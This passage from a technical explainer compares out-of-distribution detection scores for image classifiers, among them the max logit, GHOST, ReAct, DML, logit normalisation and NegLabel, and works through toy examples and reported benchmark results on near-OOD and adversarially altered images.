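|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 0 | 1 | 61.3 | 74.3 |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 0.59 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.50 | 76.1 | 88.0 |

A standard network with the MSP had an AUROC of 86.7%, so the evidential network did better only with the exponential. The AUROCs follow the same order as the accuracies, which suggests that part of the difference comes from how well the networks learned the known classes. Pandey and Yu didn't report results for the max logit.

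Their remedy is an extra term in the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class. This term is strongest when the evidence is zero, where the ordinary loss has no effect. The AUROC rose only slightly, to 88.3%, but the effect on the training images was much larger. In a test with a strong penalty on wrong evidence, the uncertainty was at least 0.99 for all 50,000 training images with the rectifier and for 48,318 with the exponential. With the exponential and the extra term together, it was that high for only 30.

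Unfamiliar images didn't usually have zero evidence either. With the extra term, the average uncertainty was 0.76 for SVHN and 0.27 for CIFAR-100. In a network with 100 classes, an uncertainty of 0.76 means about 32 units of total evidence.

In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) extended the remedy to a wider family of functions. They describe high uncertainty far from the training data as a deliberate feature of evidential networks. But they also cite work that found cases where evidential uncertainty is misleading, and their remedy addresses the training problem rather than that criticism.

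### The baseline in CLIP

CLIP turns an image and the name of each class into vectors of length one. The logit for a class is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the image's vector, multiplied by a scale factor of about 100 in the published models. A logit of zero would mean the vectors are at right angles, but even unrelated images and names usually have a positive cosine. For example, a cosine of 0.17 gives a logit of 17.

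CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and its loss applies a softmax to their similarities. As in an ordinary classifier, adding the same offset to every similarity doesn't change the loss. But CLIP's class vectors come from text and have a fixed length, so weight decay can't make them sum to zero. Class names placed in the same sentence, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a car", also produce similar vectors. Their common part acts like the vector u in the toy example and raises all the logits together.

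The baseline can vary with the kind of image. Suppose it is 17 for familiar photographs and 19 for unfamiliar ones, and the largest logit is 13 above the baseline for familiar photographs but 9 above it for unfamiliar ones. The max logits are then 30 and 28, so the higher baseline for unfamiliar photographs reduces the difference from 4 to 2. The baselines needn't differ, though, since Liang and colleagues observed that the average logits of familiar and unfamiliar images are often similar.

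They also write that applying a softmax to CLIP's logits generally separates the two groups better than the max logit does, because the softmax denominator includes every class's logit. The softmax also removes any baseline that the classes share.

### One threshold for every model or class

A threshold chosen for one model usually won't work for another, even if both use a softmax and have logits that sum to zero. Suppose a network gives an image's top class a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The max logit is 6.1 if the network has ten classes and 11.5 if it has a thousand. A threshold of 8 would reject the image in the ten-class network and accept it in the thousand-class one, although both give the top class the same probability. In a sigmoid network, a probability of 99% corresponds to a logit of 4.6, whatever the number of classes.

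Networks with the same classes can also produce logits of different sizes, because longer training tends to increase the logits and weight decay limits them. Anyone who replaces or retrains a network therefore has to set the threshold again with held-out familiar images.

Typical scores also vary between classes within one network. A class with a longer weight vector or a larger bias can get higher logits from equally clear images, and a class whose images vary a lot may have many low scores. Guarrera and colleagues tested a single threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images overall. In an ImageNet network, it accepted between 72.9% and 100% of the images assigned to each class. In a CIFAR-10 network, the range was 91.2% to 97.5%.

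Using a separate threshold for each predicted class narrowed the range on ImageNet to between 90.0% and 94.9%. If the predicted class's threshold is subtracted from the max logit, zero becomes the cut-off for every class.

But using a separate threshold for each class raised the average share of unfamiliar images that the ImageNet network accepted from 57% to 65%. A class with low typical scores gets a low threshold, which also lets in more of the unfamiliar images that the network assigns to it. On two CIFAR-100 networks, however, the share fell by 2 to 3 points. Separate thresholds spread false alarms more evenly across classes, but they don't necessarily improve detection.

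### GHOST

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, used class-specific information to adjust the score itself. For each class, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of every feature over the correctly classified training images. For a new image, the method takes the predicted class and computes

s = sum of |feature − class mean| / class standard deviation over all features

GHOST score = max logit / s

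An image whose features are unusual for its predicted class has a large s and therefore a low score. Suppose the mean features for class A in the toy classifier are (4, 0.5, 0.5) and the standard deviations are (1, 0.5, 0.5). A familiar image with features (3.5, 0.5, 1) has a max logit of 5.5, an s of 1.5 and a GHOST score of 3.7. The unfamiliar image that strongly matches A, with features (3, 0, 0), has a higher max logit of 6, but its s is 3 and its GHOST score is 2.

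The next table gives results for a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The easy and hard sets contain images from ImageNet classes outside the thousand known ones, and OpenImage-O comes from a public image database. The first number is the AUROC in percent. The second measures how much results vary across the known classes when a single threshold accepts 10% of unfamiliar images. It is the standard deviation across classes of the share of images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, divided by the mean share. Lower values mean less variation between classes.

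| Unfamiliar images | GHOST | MSP | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 84 / 0.32 | 80 / 0.55 | 75 / 0.68 |
| Hard set | 81 / 0.36 | 75 / 0.60 | 71 / 0.61 |
| NINCO | 91 / 0.21 | 83 / 0.45 | 79 / 0.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 95 / 0.17 | 87 / 0.38 | 82 / 0.52 |

GHOST beats the max logit by 9 to 13 points in AUROC, and its results are much more even across classes. Some of the improvement in evenness comes from accepting more of the familiar images overall, which raises the mean and so lowers the measure of unevenness. GHOST also had the best AUROC in the same tests on a large convolutional network.

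The method takes its name from the hypothesis that each feature follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution within a class. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this and rejected normality for about 3% of the distributions in their two main networks. They considered this consistent with the hypothesis, but they had corrected for the number of tests, and with that correction we would expect far fewer rejections if all the distributions were normal. The score can still work, because it uses only means and standard deviations.

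GHOST divides the largest logit by s, a measure of how unusual the image's features are, so it doesn't put the logits of different classes on a common scale. The score also depends on where zero lies. If the largest logit is negative, dividing it by a larger s raises the score, so an image with more unusual features would look more familiar. A softmax network whose logits sum to zero avoids this problem because its largest logit can't be negative, but a sigmoid network may not avoid it.

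## When unfamiliar inputs score high

The toy classifier gives a high score to an unfamiliar image that strongly matches class A. An image can also score high without resembling any known class, if its pixel values are extreme or a few features respond much more strongly than they do to familiar images. Other images may score high because they contain a known object next to the new one, or because someone altered them on purpose.

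### Scaling an input up

Each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, as long as changes to the input don't switch any rectifier between passing a number on and replacing it with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to work out what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing number α.

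1. The possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions, and the network is linear within each.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. As α grows, αx therefore crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α × s_k + a_k. The slope s_k depends on the direction of x, and a_k is a constant.
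4. If one class has a larger slope than all the others, its lead grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

For almost every x, one class has the largest slope, provided no two classes have identical weights in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLUs and average or max pooling.

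The theorem is about the MSP, and the max logit doesn't have to grow with it. If two classes have logits −α and −2α, then at α = 10 the MSP is above 0.9999, but the max logit is −10 and keeps falling as α grows. In a network whose logits always sum to zero, however, their slopes in α also sum to zero. The largest slope must then be positive, so the max logit grows without limit. The theorem doesn't cover ViTs, and the normalisation before a ViT's last layer bounds its features and therefore its logits.

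Real images are also bounded, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but after Hein and colleagues clipped the values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the results. At a factor of 28, clipping sets about 96% of the values to 1, leaving an almost blank, bright image.

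#### Why outputs can also shrink

The theorem describes only inputs far along a straight line, and the logits can fall over a long distance before they start to grow. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Kang and colleagues that outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The shifts they tested, such as rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch, mostly change what is in the image without pushing pixel values out of range.

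In measurements by Hein and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs usually had lower confidence than familiar ones, but inputs with very high confidence were close by. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 74% to 80% on four other image collections and 83% on noise. When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the average rose to 100%.

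Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on inputs close to it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of the softmax score against SVHN from 85.0% to 98.1%, with no loss of accuracy. Against CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC hardly changed (85.6% before and 85.2% after). The median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so the training delayed the growth but didn't prevent it.

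### A few very large activations

Features can also become unusually large for ordinary photographs. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) looked at the average value of each feature in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages were nearly the same for all features on ImageNet photographs, but they varied much more on iNaturalist photographs of plants, where a few were very high.

Suppose an unfamiliar image has the features (6, 3, 3) in the toy classifier. Its logit for A is 2 × 6 − 3 − 3 = 6, although it also has strong features of B and C. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum value c before the last layer computes the logits:

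clipped feature = the smaller of the feature and c

With a clipping limit of c = 4, the features become (4, 3, 3) and the logit falls to 2. The clear image of an A, with features (4, 0.5, 0.5), keeps its logit of 7. Clipping doesn't lower the logit of the unfamiliar image with the strong match, whose features are (3, 0, 0), because none of them exceeds the limit.

Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of the feature values on familiar images are below it. They used the energy score for their main tests and didn't report results for the max logit, but the two scores are often close. The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in percent, with in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class.

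| Network and training data | Energy score | Energy score with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 86.2 / 58.4 | 93.0 / 31.4 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 84.9 / 62.4 | 89.5 / 45.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 82.8 / 71.9 | 87.5 / 59.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 / 35.6 | 94.3 / 32.9 |

The results depend heavily on the clipping limit. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, clipping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised the FPR95 to 74.6%, which is worse than with no clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also reduced the accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%, but using the original features to classify the images that the system accepts avoids this loss.

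#### Where the large values come from

Sun and colleagues suggest batch normalisation as one cause. This step subtracts a feature's average over the training data and divides by its standard deviation, and these statistics may not suit unfamiliar images. When they used statistics computed from a batch of unfamiliar images, the abnormal values disappeared and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for clipping. Choosing the statistics this way requires knowing which images are unfamiliar, so the result isn't a fair estimate of what better statistics could achieve. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had abnormal activations, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

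Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that clipping lowers the logits of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones. The argument assumes that the activations of unfamiliar images are skewed towards high values, and that each class's weights have a positive sum. They note that one can always meet the second condition by adding a constant to every weight, which doesn't change the probabilities. But this changes the max logit and the energy score, as the shifted toy classifiers showed. If the weights for each feature sum to zero across the classes, the condition can't hold for all classes at once. The experiments don't depend on this condition, so they are better evidence than the derivation.

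#### Pruning, and results on newer networks

DICE addresses a similar problem by pruning the last layer's weights. Its developers had reported substantial gains in AUROC on unfamiliar images from other datasets, but Dietterich and Guyer found little or no gain on new classes from the same dataset. ASH, a later method, prunes the activations instead. It removes the weakest ones and can rescale the rest.

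On the difficult test set of Rozumnyi and colleagues, clipping improved the energy score's FPR95 on only one of eight ImageNet networks. DICE and ASH also did worse than the plain energy score on seven. Clipping didn't help on a ResNet-50, the design on which it first did well, so the age of the network can't be the whole explanation. The unfamiliar images were also much closer to the known classes than those in the original tests of clipping. With the strongest of the eight classifiers and an older, easier dataset, clipping had the lowest FPR95 of the 21 scores, at 11.9%.

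### Direction and length

As explained earlier, a logit without a bias is the product of two vector lengths and a cosine. Zhang and Xiang, in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), leave out the biases and treat all weight vectors as equally long, which is nearly true after long training. The score then has two parts:

max logit = constant × length of z × largest cosine between z and any w_k

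The cosine measures whether the features have the right proportions for a known class, and the length, or norm, measures how strong they are overall. In the toy classifier, each detects a different kind of unfamiliar image.

| Image | Feature vector z | Length | Largest cosine | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image of an A | (4, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.1 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Difficult image of an A | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.7 | 0.49 | 2 |
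| Unfamiliar, faint match with A | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, unusually strong features | (6, 3, 3) | 7.3 | 0.33 | 6 |

The length correctly ranks the faint match below both familiar images, while the cosine ranks it above them. The cosine correctly ranks the image with unusually strong features below both familiar images, but the length ranks it above them. The max logit ranks the faint match correctly, but it ranks the image with strong features above the difficult A.

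Zhang and Xiang tested both parts of the max logit, the cosine and the length, on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with six unfamiliar datasets. The cosine alone had an AUROC of 81.8%, slightly better than the max logit's 81.0%, while the length alone had only 56.9%. Zhang and Xiang conclude that the length limits the max logit's performance.

#### Adding instead of multiplying

Their fix, called DML, adds the two parts so that one can choose how much each counts:

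DML = λ × largest cosine + length of z

DML divides each of its two parts by that part's total over familiar data before adding them, because they have different scales. It sets λ by testing on random noise. On CIFAR-100, DML raised AUROC from 81.0% to 82.3%, but FPR95 worsened slightly, from 73.1% to 74.0%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, AUROC rose from 86.6% to 87.3% and FPR95 fell from 61.2% to 54.7%. These gains are fairly small, and on one of the six CIFAR-100 tests, DML's AUROC was about five points lower than the max logit's.

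#### When the length helps

The weak result for feature vector length seems to conflict with Vaze and colleagues, who found that length alone worked remarkably well. Zhang and Xiang also observed that unfamiliar images had shorter feature vectors on average throughout training. But two groups can have different averages and still overlap so much that the AUROC is near 50%.

The overlap comes partly from difficult familiar images. Ordinary training lengthens the vectors of images that the network already classifies correctly, which leaves difficult ones short, like the difficult A in the table. Zhang and Xiang tried three changes to training that affect this:

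- A cosine classifier uses only the cosine, multiplied by a constant, as the logit during training. Lengthening a vector then no longer reduces the loss.
- Centre loss adds a penalty for the distance between a feature vector and the average for its class, so vectors of the same class become similar in length.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, so training concentrates on difficult ones.

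The next table gives AUROCs in percent for six versions of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The spread measures how much feature vectors vary within a class relative to the differences between classes, so a low value means tight clusters.

| Last layer and loss | Spread | Length | Cosine | Max logit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, centre | 251 | 89.9 | 77.4 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| Cosine, ordinary | 396 | 76.4 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
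| Cosine, focal | 554 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 83.4 | 89.4 |
| Linear, centre | 2,106 | 64.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| Linear, ordinary | 3,778 | 56.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Linear, focal | 4,115 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 83.1 |

Among the six, the length always works better when the clusters are tighter. In the first row it beats the cosine by more than 12 points, and in the last it does worse than guessing. So the length makes the score less accurate in networks with widely spread features, but it can be the more useful part when familiar images form tight clusters. Length may have worked so well in the network of Vaze and colleagues because it had only six known classes and probably fewer difficult images.

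Zhang and Xiang used this to build DML+, which takes the cosine from a network trained with focal loss and the length from a second one trained with centre loss. DML+ had an AUROC of 91.6% and an FPR95 of 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and 93.2% and 29.8% on ImageNet. It needs twice the training and memory, and most of the gain on ImageNet comes from the centre-loss network, where the length alone had an AUROC of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 30.5%.

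All these results come from convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. In a ViT, the final normalisation limits how much the lengths of the feature vectors can differ, so separating length from cosine should matter less.

### Training with normalised logits

Logit normalisation, which Wei and others introduced in 2022, also removes the incentive to lengthen vectors, but does so by dividing the list of logits by its length before computing the training loss. The clear image of an A has the logits (7, −3.5, −3.5), with a length of 8.6, so the loss uses 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41 (multiplied by a constant). Doubling the features would double the original logits but leave these numbers unchanged. At test time, the method calculates its detection score from the unnormalised logits.

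Zhang and Xiang compare it with the max logit of ordinarily trained networks. The table gives average AUROC / FPR95 in percent over the unfamiliar datasets.

| Network and training data | Max logit, ordinary training | Logit normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 36.4 | 96.9 / 15.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 58.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.0 / 67.5 | 81.8 / 67.0 |
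| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 83.3 / 70.8 | 77.8 / 71.2 |

The large gains are on the Wide ResNet, and the method's figures for that network on CIFAR-100 come from its original paper. On the other two networks, the method had a lower AUROC than the max logit. Zhang and Xiang, who were comparing it with their own method, note that it has a setting that needs tuning, so a different choice might have given better results.

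It is less clear how well logit normalisation works on recent large networks. The 21 scores that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared all use finished networks, whereas logit normalisation has to be applied during training. Anyone who downloads a large pretrained classifier would therefore have to retrain it, which takes a lot of compute.

### A known object beside a new one

If a photograph shows a dog next to an unfamiliar machine, the dog's features can give the whole image a high score, so the machine goes undetected. Dietterich and Guyer predicted this but didn't test it.

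The effect probably depends on how much of the image the known object fills. A ResNet averages each feature over all positions in the image. If an A fills half the image and the rest activates no features, the features (4, 0.5, 0.5) shrink to (2, 0.25, 0.25) and the max logit falls from 7 to 3.5. The image still scores higher than the difficult A, but it may not pass the threshold.

The score is partly right about such an image, since a known class is present, but a single score for the whole image can't also indicate that another object is unknown. Dietterich and Guyer recommend finding the objects first and then scoring each separately, which works only if the object detector also finds things it wasn't trained on. They also propose training a detector for any interesting content. A region that this detector flags but that activates few of the learned features could then contain a new object.

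Many benchmarks can't measure how often this happens. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, counted an image as OOD only if it contained no visible object from any ImageNet class. This rule makes the labels clear, but it excludes the mixed scenes that a camera in a street or a home would often record.

### Deliberate small changes

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that an attacker could very easily raise at least one logit by altering an image slightly, and so hide a new class from detection. Lowering the score of a familiar image might be harder, because several logits may have to fall. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) tested both attacks in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, using a network with 20 known classes from TinyImageNet and assuming the attacker had full access to it.

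When the attacker knew which images were unfamiliar and raised only their scores, the AUROC of the max logit fell from 83% to as low as 1%, which means the ranking was almost completely reversed. Lowering only the scores of familiar images reduced the AUROC to 6%.

When the attacker altered every image to raise its score, the AUROC changed much less, because familiar images also scored higher. A system with a fixed threshold would still accept many more unfamiliar images, since the typical score rose above 99% of the original scores. Lowering every score damaged the ranking more than raising every score did, apparently because the scores of familiar images fell further than those of unfamiliar ones.

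Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using an image's response to such a change as a new detection score. Its AUROC was 81%, and it was strongly correlated with the original max logit, so it seems to add little. They tested only one dataset and one small network, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. When the changes were large, they were plainly visible and the scores became random.

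## Unfamiliar classes that resemble the trained ones

In the toy classifier, the unfamiliar image with features (3, 0, 0) scores 6, only one less than the clear image of an A. If class A is zebra and the first feature responds to stripes, the image might show an okapi, a giraffe relative with striped legs. The okapi has the feature that matters most for the zebra logit, and the network has no feature that counts against the okapi being a zebra.

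A fourth feature, for brown fur, could lower the okapi's max logit. Suppose its weight were −1 for A and 0.5 for B and C, and the okapi's value for it were 3. The okapi's logit for A would fall from 6 to 3, and its other two logits would rise from −3 to −1.5, so its max logit would be 3. But if stripes are enough to tell zebras from everything else in the training data, a feature for brown fur would hardly reduce the training loss, and the network may never learn one.

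*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes a small experiment with an unfamiliar class that resembles a trained one. A ResNet-18 learned to distinguish CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features it computed for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because separating cats from vehicles hadn't required it to learn how cats differ from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't give the max logit's result for this network, but the max logit depends on the same features.

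The resemblance that matters is in the network's features, and people may not notice it. In a second experiment in the same paper, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Researchers mostly use the term near-OOD for unfamiliar classes that people would say look or sound like the trained ones, such as a new species of bird, but a network with few classes can also confuse things that nobody would call similar.

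### Two overlapping distributions

A simple model shows how overlap affects the AUROC. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a normal distribution with mean μ_ID and standard deviation σ_ID, and those of unfamiliar images follow another with mean μ_OOD and standard deviation σ_OOD. If we draw one score from each and subtract the unfamiliar one from the familiar one, the difference is also normal. Its mean is μ_ID − μ_OOD and its variance is σ_ID² + σ_OOD². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

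AUROC = Φ((μ_ID − μ_OOD) / √(σ_ID² + σ_OOD²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The table gives three examples in which both groups have the same standard deviation. All FPR95s in this section treat familiar images as the positive class.

| Familiar mean | Unfamiliar mean | Standard deviation | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
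| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.92 | 36% |

In the second row, the unfamiliar classes share more features with the known ones, so their mean score rises from 4 to 8 and the AUROC drops to 0.68. The third row has the same means as the second but a smaller spread, and its AUROC equals that of the first row because only the ratio of the gap between the means to the spread matters. A method can therefore improve detection by making the scores within each group more uniform, without lowering the mean score of unfamiliar images.

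Real test sets usually mix unfamiliar classes of both kinds. Each unfamiliar image counts equally in the AUROC, so a set drawn half from the first row's distribution and half from the second's has an AUROC of 0.80. Adding images of easy classes can make a detector look good even if it is poor at recognising the difficult ones.

### Easy and hard splits

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to measure the effect of similarity directly. For birds, they used CUB, which covers 200 species and labels every image for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They measured the similarity between species by comparing how often each attribute appears in each one. They trained a network on 100 of the species and sorted the other 100 into easy, medium and hard groups by their similarity to the first 100. They did the same for types of aircraft.

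ImageNet has no such attributes, so they used its hierarchy of concepts, in which an elephant, for example, is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. For each class outside the thousand known ones, they added up the number of steps through the hierarchy to every known class. They then selected 1,000 distant classes for the easy split and 1,000 close ones for the hard split.

The table shows the AUROC of the max logit on a ResNet-50, in percent. For birds and aircraft, the hard column combines the medium and hard groups.

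| Known classes | Easy / hard classes | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 32 / 68 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| 50 types of aircraft | 20 / 30 | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7 | 72.8 |

The AUROC falls by 6 to 9 points from the easy to the hard classes. If the scores were normal with a constant spread, the gap between the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar classes would shrink by about 30% for birds and aircraft and by 24% for ImageNet. The number of unfamiliar classes mattered much less than their similarity to the trained ones. When Vaze and colleagues went from 1,000 to 10,000 random unfamiliar ImageNet classes, the results got worse by only about 0.6 points.

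The bird and aircraft results are more convincing because all the images within each collection show the same broad kind of object, so a change of subject or photographic style can't explain much of the result. Vaze and colleagues also started from a network trained on unlabelled photographs of places rather than on ImageNet, which includes birds and aircraft.

The ImageNet splits are a cruder measure of resemblance. A class that has one very close relative among the known classes but is far from all the others gets a large total distance, so it could end up in the easy split. The hierarchy is also based on meaning, so two classes can be far apart in it even if they look alike. Some images in both splits show trained classes, which probably also lowers the AUROCs.

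AUROC depends on more than how closely the unfamiliar classes resemble the trained ones. Even the hard bird classes have a slightly higher AUROC than the easy ImageNet classes, although all the birds are close relatives by ordinary standards. The bird network had to learn only 100 classes, all of the same kind, and was more accurate than the ImageNet network (86.2% compared with 78.8%).

### Unfamiliar species

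The Species test by Hendrycks and colleagues has many more known classes, with three networks trained on about 11,000 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the usual thousand classes come from. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of wildlife. The full set has over 700,000 images of more than a thousand species, none of which are classes in ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROCs in percent for two of the networks.

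| Unfamiliar group | MSP, ResNet | Max logit, ResNet | Max logit, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microorganisms | 76.3 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Protozoa | 72.9 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| Fungi | 66.0 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| Plants | 68.4 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| Fish | 40.6 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Insects | 46.8 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| Arachnids | 45.6 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| Mollusks | 44.5 | 51.9 | 49.8 |
| Mammals | 45.0 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Amphibians | 40.1 | 48.3 | 49.0 |
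| Mean | 54.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |

The max logit on the ResNet has an AUROC of 48% to 56% for the six groups of animals and 75% to 83% for the other four groups. This is probably because ImageNet-21K contains many animals, so an unfamiliar salamander closely resembles more of the trained classes than a microorganism does. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't measure how similar each group is to the trained classes, so this explanation is untested.

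Overlap alone can't push the AUROC below 50%, because two identical distributions give exactly 50%. For amphibians, the unfamiliar images must score slightly higher than familiar ones. This can happen because the test compares unfamiliar frogs with images of every known class, including many unrelated to frogs. Suppose known frogs score 12, unfamiliar frogs 9 and known kitchen tools 6. If 60% of the familiar images show kitchen tools and the rest show frogs, the AUROC is only 40%. In this example, a separate threshold for frogs would still distinguish every known frog from every unfamiliar one.

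Hendrycks and colleagues write that the max logit was better than the MSP on all the unfamiliar datasets for all three networks, but their table has two exceptions, both for mammals. The MSP was ahead by 0.1 points on the ViT and by 1.8 points on the third network, an MLP-Mixer. These differences are small compared with the average gain from using the max logit, which was about 8 points on each network.

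### Images that people had mistaken for trained classes

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet's validation set and had already confused people. A project called ReImageNet relabelled the set's 50,000 images in 2026. Its annotators didn't assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes, marking 474 as belonging to no class and 2,123 as uncertain.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then examined all 2,597 images again:

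1. For each image, two annotators received a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also received the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one.
2. Each annotator decided separately whether the image showed a known class, showed something outside the thousand classes, or was ambiguous. An image could count as unfamiliar only if the annotator could name what it showed.
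3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

This left 655 unfamiliar images of 522 different things. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The annotators considered 358 of the 655 to show close siblings of the class in the original label. For example, ImageNet had labelled a tayra as a weasel and a concert tuba as a French horn. Other errors were looser associations, such as a hexagonal pattern labelled as a honeycomb.

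The unfamiliar images were collected by the same process as the familiar ones, so differences in style or resolution should give a detector little help. The set is also deliberately difficult, since every image had once been mistaken for a member of a trained class. The error rates therefore apply to lookalikes, and a system in use would probably encounter many easier images too.

The table gives AUROC / FPR95 in percent for eight networks. The last column shows the best result among the 21 scores, chosen separately for each measure.

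| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Max logit | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 71.8 / 85.8 | 71.8 / 87.0 | 74.2 / 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2 | 71.7 / 78.0 | 70.8 / 73.6 | 77.9 / 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1 | 73.7 / 78.0 | 72.8 / 73.1 | 80.3 / 69.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3 | 73.5 / 77.3 | 71.5 / 71.5 | 83.1 / 67.8 |
| ViT-B | 89.3 | 75.5 / 78.3 | 78.6 / 74.4 | 81.4 / 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 89.1 | 75.7 / 79.1 | 77.3 / 72.1 | 77.5 / 68.7 |
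| EVA02-L | 91.5 | 74.4 / 70.5 | 72.0 / 67.8 | 84.2 / 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1 | 75.3 / 80.2 | 79.4 / 71.6 | 81.0 / 64.4 |

At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the max logit also accepts at least two thirds of the unfamiliar ones on every network. This false positive rate (FPR95) is lower for the max logit than for the MSP on every network except the ResNet-50, but the max logit has a better AUROC on only three of the eight networks.

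On EVA02-L, the most accurate of the networks, the max logit has a better FPR95 than the MSP (67.8% compared with 70.5%) but a worse AUROC (72.0% compared with 74.4%), so their ROC curves cross. The max logit does better at the lenient threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, and the MSP must do better at some stricter ones. Both differences are small for a test with only 655 unfamiliar images. The model with two normal distributions of equal spread fits the max logit's results poorly, since an AUROC of 72% would correspond to an FPR95 of about 79%, well above the actual 67.8%.

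The max logit wasn't reliably a better detector in more accurate classifiers. EVA02-L is 91.5% accurate and the ResNet-50 is 84.9% accurate, yet their max logit AUROCs are almost the same. The strong correlation that Vaze and colleagues found among ResNets evidently doesn't hold across this mix of designs and training methods.

### Supplying the missing names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested whether a network could recognise the unfamiliar images if it knew what to look for. For this they used eight vision-language models, which, like CLIP, compare an image with the names of classes. A score called NegLabel adds names of things outside the trained classes and measures how much of the image's similarity goes to the trained ones:

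score = K / (K + N)

K is the sum of exp(cosine similarity / 0.01) over the names of the trained classes, and N is the same sum over the added names.

Suppose a photograph of a weasel has a similarity of 0.31 with "weasel" and 0.28 with "tayra", while a photograph of a tayra has similarities of 0.30 and 0.33 with the same names. If only "weasel" is a trained class, the max logits are 31 and 30, which hardly differ. Adding the name "tayra" gives NegLabel scores of 0.95 for the weasel and 0.05 for the tayra.

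The benefit depends on which names one adds. The table gives the average FPR95 over the eight models. (The third row uses a related method, EOE, whose score also includes a penalty.)

| Names added | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| None, with the best of seven scores for each model | 77.8 |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the trained classes | 74.6 |
| 500 outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2 |
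| About 20 lookalikes for each trained class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 |
| The 522 correct names | 13.8 |

Five of the eight models had an FPR95 below 10% with the correct names, and the best reached 6.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the images well enough and that the difficulty is choosing the names. The result does show that the image vectors contain information that the max logit can't use, because it compares the image only with the trained classes.

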